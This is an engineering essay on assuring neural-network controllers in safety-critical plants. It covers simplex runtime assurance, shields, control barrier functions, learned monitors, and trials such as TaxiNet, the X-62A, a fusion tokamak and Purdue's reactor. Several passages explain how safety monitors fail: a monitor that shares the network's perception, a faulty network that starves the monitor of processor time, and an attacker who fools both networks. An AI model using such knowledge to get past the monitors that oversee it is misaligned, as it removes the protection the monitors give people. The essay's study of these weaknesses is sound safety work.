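Littlewood and Rushby consider values of B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a very simple channel whose developers have proved it correct with a mechanical proof checker. They admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities, so their example uses the most cautious value in that range. The channel must also have passed every final test. A single failure due to a design fault invalidates the claim, and they would then replace the whole channel.

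In principle, B is the share of channels that turn out imperfect when comparable teams build them by the same method for the same job. To support B = 10⁻² at 95% confidence from a track record alone, an assessor would need about 300 such channels, all perfect. No industry has built that many comparable channels, and nobody could confirm that they were perfect. Zhao and colleagues illustrated B with the launch-interceptor experiment, where 6 of the 27 student programs never failed. This puts B at about 0.78, and 100,000 failure-free tests would lower it only to 0.74.

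Littlewood and Rushby interpret the work that goes into high-assurance aircraft software as evidence that the software may be perfect, and believe its service record agrees with this. But a good service record is equally consistent with a very low failure rate, so the value of B rests mainly on expert judgement about the design, the proof and the specification. ONR makes this judgement easier in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), where it expects that if one of several diverse systems for the most important safety functions uses a computer, another will not. An expert has little reason to doubt a hard-wired circuit that compares a pressure with a limit. If the simple channel had to interpret a camera image, its designers could not write down the property to prove, and the only defensible value of B would be close to 1.

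## Runtime assurance with simplex designs, shields and barrier functions

The simple channel at Sizewell B only has to shut the reactor down when a measurement crosses a limit. If a learned component controls a plant from moment to moment, its backup has to take over early enough to prevent an accident. In an arrangement engineers call runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks the plant and the learned controller's commands, and a trusted fallback controller overrides those commands when safety requires it.

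*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the timing problem with a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the plant inside the recoverable set, which contains only states from which the fallback controller can still keep it safe.

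### The simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known design of this kind, the simplex architecture, for upgrading software in running factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had found a way to improve a plant's yield. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control program had stopped the whole process. Running several copies of a program and taking a vote does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote the new version, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

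In a simplex design, the new controller runs the plant while a trusted one is kept as a backup. The two may give very different commands, as long as the plant stays within its safety limits. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues let audience members rewrite the software that balanced a pendulum and add any bugs they liked. The researchers report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

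Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains why the monitor only has to establish that the plant would still be recoverable after carrying out a command, not that the command is correct. In each control period, the monitor calculates every state the proposed command could lead to before the next check. If all of them lie in the recoverable set, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and by definition it keeps the plant in the set. A plant that starts inside the recoverable set therefore never leaves it.

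### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a neural network controls the inlet valve of a tank that overflows above 10 m. The inflow raises the level by at most 0.2 m a second. The valve takes 5 seconds to close, and the monitor checks the level once a second. The fallback controller only closes the valve.

In the worst case, water enters at the full rate until the valve has closed completely. The level then rises by 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 m after the fallback starts to act, so the recoverable set ends at 9.0 m. But the monitor can't wait for 9.0 m. A level just below that at one check could be almost 9.2 m at the next, and could reach almost 10.2 m before the valve closed. The monitor has to act whenever one more second under the network's control could take the level past 9.0 m, which means above

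10 − 0.2 × (5 + 1) = 8.8 m

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) says that a common technique is to shrink the recoverable set by the maximum rate of change multiplied by the time step.

#### What can still make it overflow

Suppose the network is wrong on every input and always orders the valve open. The level passes 8.8 m, the fallback closes the valve, and the water stops at 10.0 m or lower. A perfect network would do no better on this measure. An overflow requires one of the assumptions about the rest of the system to fail, so over any given period

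P(overflow) ≤ P(level reading too low) + P(valve slow or stuck) + P(inflow above its limit) + P(monitor late)

This bound does not depend on the network's error rate, on whether its errors come in runs, or on whether an attacker chooses its inputs. The developers can also retrain the network without repeating the safety analysis, which Hobbs and colleagues count among the main advantages of runtime assurance.

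The remaining assumptions matter a great deal, because the calculation left no margin.

| What goes wrong, with the monitor set at 8.8 m | Highest possible level |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 m |
| The sensor reads 0.1 m too low | 10.1 m |
| The valve takes 6 seconds to close | 10.2 m |
| The monitor misses one check | 10.2 m |
| The inflow raises the level by 0.25 m a second | 10.3 m |

A faulty network that shares a computer with the monitor can delay the monitor's check by using up processor time. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety software higher priority. Sha also wants engineers to verify that the complex software can't corrupt the simple software.

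The network's error rate does affect how often the fallback has to work. Take the shut-off valve from the first section, which sticks on average once in a million hours and which technicians test once a year. If the network drives the level past 8.8 m about once a year, the tank overflows on average 0.0044 times a year. If the network does so every hour, practically every sticking valve causes an overflow before the technicians find it. The overflow rate then equals the valve's failure rate, 0.0088 a year, or one overflow in 114 years. So even a network that is always wrong causes only twice as many overflows as one that errs about once a year, provided the extra use does not wear the valve out faster.

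### Shields

For the tank, a line of arithmetic gives the recoverable set. For plants with more complicated rules, a computer can find it by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) uses this method to build a shield, a filter that blocks an agent's unsafe actions both during and after trial-and-error learning.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes how to construct a shield. Engineers first list the plant's states, the controller's possible actions, the environment's possible moves, and the unsafe states. A program then solves the resulting game between controller and environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that keeps the plant in safe states forever, whatever the environment does. Finally, the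 engineers choose a safe replacement for each action the shield will block.

In this game for the tank, each state consists of the level, in steps of 0.2 m, and the number of seconds the valve still needs to close. The controller chooses whether to keep closing, and the environment chooses the inflow. Every level above 10 m is lost, and so is 10.0 m with a second or more of closing left, because the environment can add another 0.2 m. Working backwards from there shows that 9.8 m is lost with at least two seconds left, 9.6 m with three, 9.4 m with four and 9.2 m with five. The process stops there because the valve never needs more than five seconds. The highest safe level with the valve fully open is therefore 9.0 m, and leaving it open for another second is safe only up to 8.8 m, the same limits as the arithmetic gives.

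A shield can list the safe actions before the agent chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* proves that its shields interfere as little as possible for the given safety rule and model of the environment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that a least restrictive shield exists whenever the controller has a winning strategy.

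The calculation time is proportional to the number of states. The tank has only 306 (51 levels and 6 valve positions), but a plant described by ten variables with 50 steps each would have about 10¹⁷. Shields therefore suit problems that engineers can reduce to a coarse grid, and someone then has to show that no cell groups together states whose differences matter for safety.

### Control barrier functions

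A simplex monitor either passes a command or hands control to the fallback. A control barrier function lets a filter change the command by just as much as safety requires. Engineers look for a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and they require at every moment that

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as h does and reaches zero at the boundary, so the plant cannot cross it. If the learned controller asks for action u*, the filter sends the plant the action u that minimises

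(u − u*)²

among all the actions that satisfy the inequality. If u* already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing.

Suppose first that the tank's valve could change the inflow instantly. Let L be the level and u the rate at which it rises. With h = 10 − L and α(h) = 0.1h, the inequality becomes

u ≤ 0.1 × (10 − L)

At 8 m this permits the full 0.2 m per second, and at 9 m only 0.1. If the network outputs 0.2 at 9 m, the filter reduces it to 0.1, but it leaves an output of 0.05 unchanged. The level can approach 10 m but never exceed it.

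The real valve is slow, so a command doesn't change the rate of rise at once, and this simple h no longer works. Suppose the valve reduces the inflow steadily from 0.2 m a second to zero in 5 seconds. If the level is rising at rate v when the valve starts to close, it will rise another 12.5v² before the flow stops, so a suitable function is h = 10 − L − 12.5v². Hobbs and colleagues use the same form for a spacecraft approaching an obstacle. With α(h) = 0.1h and the inflow at its maximum, the filter starts to close the valve gently at 7.5 m, and by 9 m it requires three quarters of the full closing speed. The simplex monitor would do nothing until 8.8 m and then close the valve as fast as possible. Engineers can choose α to make the intervention later and more abrupt, or earlier and more gradual.

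Finding a suitable h for a complicated plant is hard. One alternative is to simulate the fallback during operation. Before accepting a command, the computer checks that the fallback could still bring the plant from the next state into a small region already known to be safe. If it can, the computer stores the simulated fallback plan and accepts the command. If a later check fails, the plant follows the stored plan. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is safe even when nobody has verified the fallback, which may be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that errors grow with the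 length of the stored plan.

### Experiments with learned controllers

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added retraining to the simplex design. While the fallback controls the plant, the system keeps calculating the commands the network would have given and penalises the network for any that would take the plant out of the recoverable set. The network gets control back once the plant is well clear of danger.

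Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. The rover could drive at 0.8 m a second and needed 0.2 m to stop from that speed. Its fallback braked, turned to a safe heading and drove on. The fallback had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs. They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback switched the insulin pump off. For this simulation, they deliberately stopped the network's first training too early. They then tested the networks without the fallback to see what the networks had learned.

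| Network, tested on its own | Test runs with an unrecoverable command, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Rover, after first training | 100 |
| Rover, after about 71,000 retraining updates | 8 |
| Pancreas, after shortened first training | 1,000 |
| Pancreas, after retraining | 0 |
| Pendulum, trained with unsafe commands replaced | 1,000 |
| Pendulum, trained with unsafe commands penalised | 0 |

The rover also reached its target in 970 runs instead of 865. Eight failures in 1,000 would be far too many for an unprotected controller, and zero in 1,000 shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Neither figure matters much for safety while the fallback is in place.

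The last two rows compare ways of training a network to balance a pendulum. In one, a filter replaced every unsafe command with the fallback's command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its unsafe command, and the fallback then ended the run safely. After a million training steps, the networks that had learned from replacements gave an unrecoverable command after about 15 steps on average, while those that had received penalties completed all 500. Both learning algorithms tested gave the same result. Networks trained with random safe commands as replacements also failed in every run. A network trained behind a filter may therefore never learn to avoid danger, because the filter removes the consequences of its mistakes, and a good safety record during such training is evidence only about the filter.

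*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents that learned with and without a shield in a grid world where an agent could slip into lava. The shields blocked actions whose calculated risk exceeded a threshold, 0.01 in one version and 0.001 in the other. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and broke the safety rule only a few times, which could still happen because the shields allowed a small risk by design. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training. In a second environment, the shield allowed no risk, even under the worst possible behaviour by an opponent.

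These are all simulations, in which the researchers knew the plant's rules exactly. They show that the mechanisms work when the model is right.

### Cautious fallbacks and repeated switching

The size of the recoverable set depends on the fallback. If the tank's valve took 20 seconds to close, the monitor would have to act above 5.8 m, and the network could hardly use the upper part of the tank. Better knowledge of the plant can also enlarge the recoverable set. The first calculation assumed full inflow until the valve had closed, which put the upper limit of the set at 9.0 m. If the valve reduces the flow evenly as it closes, the limit is 9.5 m.

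Excessive caution can also lead to the loss of protection, because people switch off systems that interfere too often. Hobbs and colleagues report a pilot's opinion that pilots would probably turn off an automatic system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground after a single unnecessary pull-up.

The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller after the fallback has acted. In early simplex designs, the learned controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. If the monitor returned control as soon as the tank level fell below 8.8 m, a network that opened the valve again would soon raise the level, and the valve would open and close repeatedly. This is particularly likely with a fixed network, which repeats its mistake whenever it receives the same input.

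The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away. If the tank's network had to wait until the level fell to 8.0 m, the fallback could not take over again for at least another four seconds. Phan and colleagues' rover, at full speed, switched to the fallback if the nearest obstacle would come within 0.41 m, and switched back only with 0.81 m clear. For the pancreas, they simulated the network's next few actions and returned control only if these would not trigger the fallback again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the plant to be both safe and stable before the high-performance controller resumes. Barrier functions avoid abrupt switching, but if the network is persistently wrong, the filter can still end up correcting most of its commands.

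### Disturbances outside the model

The tank's monitor protects against every inflow up to 0.2 m a second and guarantees nothing above that. Engineers can raise this limit, but doing so leaves less room for the learned controller. If the inflow could reach 0.4 m a second, the monitor would have to act above 7.6 m. Barrier functions have a robust version, in which the inequality must hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. Wider bounds also leave the controller less room.

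How well an assessor can justify such a bound depends on the plant. A pipe's width and pressure limit how fast a tank can fill. Gusts of wind have no comparable maximum, so the assessor has to estimate how often they will exceed the bound. That estimate again requires a probability and an operational profile, but for the weather, which meteorologists have long recorded, rather than for a network's mistakes.

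Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked out what evidence a neural flight controller with a barrier filter would still need for military certification. This evidence includes checks on the model of the aircraft, a table of disturbance limits, documented delays, simulations of how closely the aircraft follows commands, and expert review of the barrier functions. They point out that the argument covers only hazards that the safety constraints rule out. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area does not stop it from stalling there.

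### When the monitor sees what the network sees

The network and the monitor need separate sensors, like the two channels of a protection system. For a tank, a second level sensor of a different type is enough. An independent measurement is much harder to provide when only a camera and a neural network can recognise the danger.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make this distinction central to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report from the research institute SRI, revised in June 2025. They call the trusted monitor and its override a guard. A guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted area can use ordinary navigation equipment, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A guard that checks a self-driving car's planned manoeuvres needs the positions of other road users. If it gets them from the car's own learned perception, it will also miss any pedestrian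 the network misses.

In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never established where she was heading. A guard that relied on the software's predictions of her path could have calculated everything correctly and still found no collision to prevent.

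### Monitors that are themselves learned

Some designs add a detector that compares each input with the training data, or uses the network's own confidence, and switches to the fallback when the input looks too unfamiliar. This would help with failures caused by novelty, such as a new type of runway sign. But networks also fail on familiar inputs. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, and the networks in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments still got many test images wrong. A detector that looked only for unfamiliar data would have been unlikely to flag those errors.

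Confidence is also an unreliable warning sign. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed high until just before it lost its ring of stones, so a monitor based on that estimate would have raised the alarm too late. Disagreement between two networks is another possible warning sign, but Gottschalk and colleagues found that errors coincided most where the networks were most confident. Wrong labels may explain part of that result.

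The earlier runway-sign example shows how good such a monitor would have to be. Glare affected 1% of approaches and made the system miss nearly every sign on them. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the approaches with glare and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 10,000 approaches, it gives 95 useful alarms and 99 false ones, and it overlooks glare on five. Those five alone produce a miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, two and a half times the limit. To meet the limit, the monitor would have to catch about 98.3% of approaches with glare. Testers could support that figure at 95% confidence with about 180 such approaches if the monitor flagged every one.

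That test is practical because developers already know that glare is a problem. They want a detector of unfamiliar inputs mainly for conditions that nobody has identified, and nobody can collect a representative sample of those. A high detection rate on glare, fog and dirty lenses is little evidence that the detector will catch them. If the detector is a fixed neural network, it also has its own failure region, and an attacker with copies of both networks can search for an input that fools both.

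A narrower task may be easier to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards, each suited to one kind of situation, such as dense traffic or an open motorway. A detector would only have to recognise which situation the car is in. They think engineers might be able to build the detector without machine learning, but safety would then depend partly on it.

### Plants that can stop and plants that cannot

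A fallback is easiest to design when the plant has a safe state it can stay in. The tank is safe with its valve closed, unless the water then floods something upstream. A reactor can be shut down, and its fallback then has to keep the core cool but does not have to generate electricity. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference in ability as essential to simplex designs, in which the fallback only has to maintain or restore safety, not do everything the learned controller does.

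An aircraft benefits less from this difference because it must eventually land to stay safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that a helicopter-like aircraft can come to rest, while an aeroplane may have to circle in clear airspace. Circling is safe only until the fuel runs low. If a camera-guided network fails during a landing, the fallback can climb away, but the aircraft then needs another way to land. The recoverable set therefore shrinks as the aircraft burns fuel, and it depends on whether a suitable airport is within reach.

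Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which end an emergency and hand control back, from reversionary controllers, which finish the job in a simpler way. A learned flight controller that might fail for the rest of the flight needs a reversionary controller. Sha gives the Boeing 777, which uses conventional software, as an example. Its complex main controller should stay within the range of conditions that a simpler controller, derived from the Boeing 747, can handle.

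The insulin pump falls between these two cases. Switching it off stops an overdose from getting larger but can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the monitor has to act before the dose. A patient with type 1 diabetes also can't go long without insulin.

Even where a safe state exists, using it has drawbacks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants usually have a limitation system between normal control and emergency shutdown. It keeps the plant within a safe range while letting it continue to operate, which reduces demands on the shutdown system. Such a layer would be especially useful for learned controllers, because copies of one network may all fail at the same time. If ten reactors shut down together, each may be safe, but the electricity grid loses the output of all ten.

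### How far to rely on guards

Bloomfield and Rushby believe that nobody can yet understand learned components well enough to show they are free of serious faults. They would therefore trust these components as little as possible and rely on guards for assurance. If a conventional guard is simple enough to be possibly perfect, an argument like the product bound for Sizewell B can support a very strong claim about the whole system. They compare designs mainly by where the guard gets its information.

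| Design | Bloomfield and Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|
| Conventional guard with its own conventional sensing | Engineers can assure safety, but the guard may miss hazards or intervene crudely |
| Guard that relies on the controller's learned perception | Engineers cannot assure it, even if they verify the guard's calculations |
| Guard that relies on several different learned perception systems | Weak assurance |
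| The previous design, with a conventional guard behind it | The conventional guard provides the assurance, and the learned layers reduce how often it has to act |

They recommend the last of these, with simple guards tailored to particular situations where possible. A car might use a learned safety layer to change lanes around an unidentified object early enough that a crude emergency brake would rarely have to act. They expect only modest evidence for the learned layer, because it mainly serves to make interventions tolerable.

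Their report also gives many of the arguments against relying on guards. A conventional guard in a car perceives its surroundings poorly, so it may brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system had correctly decided to drive over. The main system then has to plan to avoid triggering the guard, and may choose a worse route or manoeuvre as a result. Guards also add parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues list further drawbacks, including more testing and more points of attack, and advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job. By that standard, the tank probably shouldn't use runtime assurance, since a float valve could control it.

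The most serious objection is that the guard does not cover every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American data in which human drivers' accidents fall into 37 categories, and emergency braking addresses only some of them. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against collisions from the side at junctions. Only the learned layers protect a car with such a brake against these side collisions, so the frequency and clustering of their errors matter as much as if there were no guard.

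## Flight trials, plant trials and service records

Most of the learned controllers described so far ran only in simulators. A few have also run real equipment, usually for short periods and with people or conventional systems ready to take over. To judge such a record, an assessor needs to know how long the controller ran, who supervised it, what could override it and what failed.

### Camera-guided taxiing

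TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. From each image taken by a camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A handwritten formula then sets the steering. For a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres a second, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives it as

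steering angle = −0.74 × (distance from centre line) − 0.44 × (heading error)

With this formula, a lasting error does more harm than a scattered one. If the network always places the aircraft 2 m too far to the left, the formula steers it to 2 m right of the line and keeps it there. Errors of 2 m that change sides with every image mostly cancel out, because the aircraft hardly moves between images. The average size of the error is the same in both cases, but only the lasting error breaks Boeing's requirement to stay within 1.5 m of the line.

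*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 4,000 runs of TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds, with the weather, daylight hour and starting position chosen at random. Some runs began as much as 8 m from the runway centerline, so the aircraft passed if it came within 1.5 m of the line in the first ten seconds and then stayed within that distance. It passed in 55% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, it always passed, so errors in the estimates had caused the failures.

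The failures had a few persistent causes. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. On clear afternoons the aircraft's own shadow caused errors, which the researchers confirmed by turning shadows off in the simulator. About 1,450 m along, another runway crossed the one in use and hid its markings. Aircraft that started near this crossing veered off the runway.

The crossing shows how much the average depends on the choice of test. The bad stretch was about 150 m long and the starting points were spread over 2,000 m, so only about 7.5% of runs began there. An aircraft that taxied the whole length of the runway would reach the crossing every time.

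Retraining on images from the full range of conditions raised the pass rate to 82%. A version trained on more evenly spaced conditions passed 83% of runs and left the runway in only 0.6%, a fifteenfold improvement. It no longer had the failures linked to time of day, but it still handled the crossing badly. The researchers then tried training with extra images from around the crossing.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) searched for the starting positions from which an aircraft using TaxiNet would leave the runway. Most of the positions that were safe with perfect position estimates but unsafe with the network's estimates were near the runway's left and right edges, where there is least room to recover.

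#### NASA's tracker and its monitor

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, NASA and Boeing researchers He, Schumann and Yu studied a similar centreline tracker, also in simulation, varying the starting position and heading. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centre line, and about half stayed within 40 feet. Starts to the left of the line succeeded more often than starts to the right, which could be due to the training data, the position of the camera or the steering controller.

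Errors in single images can also make a system look worse than it is. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) compared two networks for the tracker. One had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller compensated for these errors.

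The tracker's runtime monitor therefore ignores brief errors and looks for lasting ones. One of its rules raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees has not fallen to 8 degrees within about ten seconds. The monitor can switch to whichever network did better in simulations of the current conditions. If neither is good enough, it switches to a conventional fallback, which might estimate the position from speed and heading, or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator. If both networks fail at a place like the runway crossing, switching between them doesn't help there.

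*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tested a different monitor on simulated taxiing. Partway through each run, worsening conditions began to degrade the network's estimates, and a detector of unfamiliar images controlled when the fallback took over. In 900 test runs, more than 80% of the interventions prevented a failure. The researchers drew the test conditions from the same distribution as the 100 runs they had used to calibrate the detector, so the result doesn't extend to conditions outside that distribution.

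Collins Aerospace demonstrated a monitor on Boeing's taxiing platform by giving the learned component a simulated defect, and the monitor intervened in time. The demonstration tested the switching mechanism, but not whether the monitor would notice a defect nobody had planted.

#### On a real aircraft

Boeing (2025) reports that a Cessna Caravan taxied automatically at a NASA site in California. Engineers in a trailer sent taxi instructions to the aircraft. The pilots accepted them, then either steered manually or turned on the automatic system and kept their hands mostly off the controls. Conditions at the site were "pristine", so Boeing added simulated airport activity.

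Boeing's account gives no running time, number of interventions or list of failures. It mentions "sensors and advanced systems" but not whether a neural network did the steering. The trial is therefore not evidence about TaxiNet or learned components in general.

NASA has also flown small drones with a safety system that runs independently of the autopilot. According to Ancel (2024), the system assesses risk in flight and can start an emergency procedure by itself or through the pilot. The design treats the autopilot as untrusted, whether or not it was trained on data.

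### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used a trusted override in its F-16 fighters since 2014, when it began fitting them with an automatic ground collision avoidance system. The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map, and calculates whether a standard recovery would still clear the ground. At nearly the last possible moment, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system.

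Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credits the system with saving more than a dozen pilots. One was a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. The system contains no learned component, and the untrusted controller it guards against is the pilot. It uses navigation data and a map, so it works even if the pilot can't see anything. A guard for a learned flight controller could use the same information.

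The number of rescues does not measure the system's reliability, because it leaves out the times the system should have acted and did not. Even a record of twelve rescues in twelve emergencies would show only that the probability of failure on demand is below about 22%, at 95% confidence. Most of the evidence for the system's reliability therefore has to come from analysis and flight tests. The system also does not protect against hazards it was not designed to handle, such as other aircraft or an obstacle missing from the map.

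Researchers have since flown a more general safety filter on an F-16 with a human pilot. The filter limited acceleration and altitude and kept the aircraft inside a permitted area, changing the pilot's commands only as far as safety required. The aircraft stayed within these limits throughout the tests.

Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the controller, and the US research agency DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The programme changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Littlewood's rule restarts the count after each change, so very little of that flying counts towards the final version.

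### A chemical column

In January and February 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The control-system company Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, had trained it in a simulator. It directly set valves on a distillation column to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had previously set these valves by hand because changes in the weather upset the column too much for the conventional controllers to handle.

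The companies reported stable operation and no off-specification product. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business, adopted the controller permanently in 2023 after about a year of use. It reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control.

All 35 days of the first trial were in winter, so they contained no evidence about summer temperatures. The longer period, a full year, adds hours and also covers every season once. However, hot days in the same week, like runway images from the same flight, are not independent of each other.

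Operators continued to supervise the column, and the learned controller replaced manual control of some valves but left the plant's protection against accidents in place. Its errors would usually waste product or energy. They would matter for safety if they caused more demands on the protection system, as with the tank whose network kept driving the level too high. Judging whether they did would require knowing how many times operators or automatic limits had to intervene.

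### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak, the most common type of experimental fusion machine, confines a very hot plasma with magnetic fields. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne published experiments in which a neural network controlled the plasma in a tokamak called TCV. The network, trained entirely in simulation, set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several configurations, including two separate plasmas at once. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed over to the network at a set time.

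An experiment on TCV lasts only two or three seconds. The network produces 20,000 outputs in a two-second pulse, or a million in fifty pulses. Because each output affects the next measurement, the assessor should count this as fifty trials. Showing that the network loses control in fewer than 1% of pulses would take about 300 consecutive pulses without a failure, under the conditions in which it will be used.

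Losing control of the plasma in a tokamak usually ends the pulse. This is tolerable on a small research machine, so testing a learned controller there is relatively low-risk. In a machine built to produce power, the sudden loss of a much larger plasma could damage the walls and magnets.

In work published in 2024, a team led from Princeton used two learned components on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. One network predicted how likely the plasma was to develop a tearing instability, which can destroy it. The other, a controller, adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep that predicted likelihood low. The controller avoided the instability in the reported experiments. But it was trained using the first network's predictions, so if those are wrong for some kind of plasma, the controller may steer towards that kind.

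### Purdue's research reactor

PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, was the first in the United States to be licensed for fully digital instrumentation and control. *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2026), published in July, describes how computers in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power through a cloud service in Virginia. In September, Patel (2026) reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that Purdue engineers had made such an adjustment for the first time in the United States. Both reports probably refer to the same test.

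The test had two stages. In the first, an ordinary digital control loop adjusted the power. In the second, the researchers added a model trained by reinforcement learning. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) says that this model made the loop "more autonomous". The task was only to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand during the live adjustments.

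#### What protected the reactor

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment in detail. A digital twin is a computer model that follows a real plant by continually taking in its measurements. The reactor's control system sends data to the twin through a one-way link. The twin sends commands only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which slightly changes the reactor's power by moving an auxiliary rod containing indium foils. The reactor's own system still controls the three real control rods, and its safety systems had final authority throughout the test.

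A learned controller that was wrong on every input could therefore do no more than move the auxiliary rod in the worst possible way. If the reactor can tolerate that, its safety does not depend on the network's error rate or on who chooses the inputs. This argument depends on a reliable figure for the rod's greatest effect. Theos and colleagues measured the effect with the rod at different positions, while an operator adjusted the reactor to compensate. Their measurements were least certain above 30 cm, where moving the rod changed the neutron count very little.

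This protection also means the test cannot show whether the controller would be safe with more power over the reactor. The test shows that the arrangement can work, but Idaho National Laboratory does not report the running time or the number of adjustments or interventions, so the test does not support any particular failure rate.

#### Errors in the digital twin

A controller that learns or plans with a digital twin also depends on the twin's accuracy, and the twin's average error hides large local errors. One of the twin's networks predicts how neutrons are distributed in the core. Its predictions differed from the detailed simulation by 3.6% on average, but by up to 70% near the control rods, the neutron source and the edges of the field. Theos and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the low neutron flux there, which inflates percentage errors. The average error was 17.8% against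 measurements from gold foils placed in the reactor. The twin's predictions of total power were off by 9.2% on average over two cycles of raising and lowering the power.

The twin also checks its incoming data for anomalies. At the paper's example setting, a normal measurement has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. At one measurement a second, that would be about 180 false alarms an hour. Theos and colleagues can add a margin to the threshold, and they suggest counting alarms over time to tell lasting faults from brief disturbances.

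Chatzidakis (2026), whose group runs the project, describes a more ambitious design for the same reactor. Fixed rules first limit the actions the controller may consider. A neural network forecasts the effect of each remaining action, a scoring system picks the best, and the controller rejects any action forecast to exceed a safety limit. Unlike the fixed rules, this last check depends on the network, so a wrong forecast could make a dangerous action appear to stay within limits. Chatzidakis also notes that data from abnormal conditions, where the forecasts matter most, can be scarce.

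### Sensor spikes on an Airbus A330

The sensor measuring the auxiliary rod's position at Purdue sometimes picked up reflections and produced false readings. The researchers moved the sensor and averaged its readings to suppress the noise. On 7 October 2008, a filter meant to handle a similar problem failed on an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth.

One of the aircraft's three air data units began to send spikes in its readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers compared the three units' readings. If one suddenly differed from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the live data. A single spike did no harm, but the computers treated a second spike as valid if it was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. This happened twice within a few minutes, and each time the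 computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

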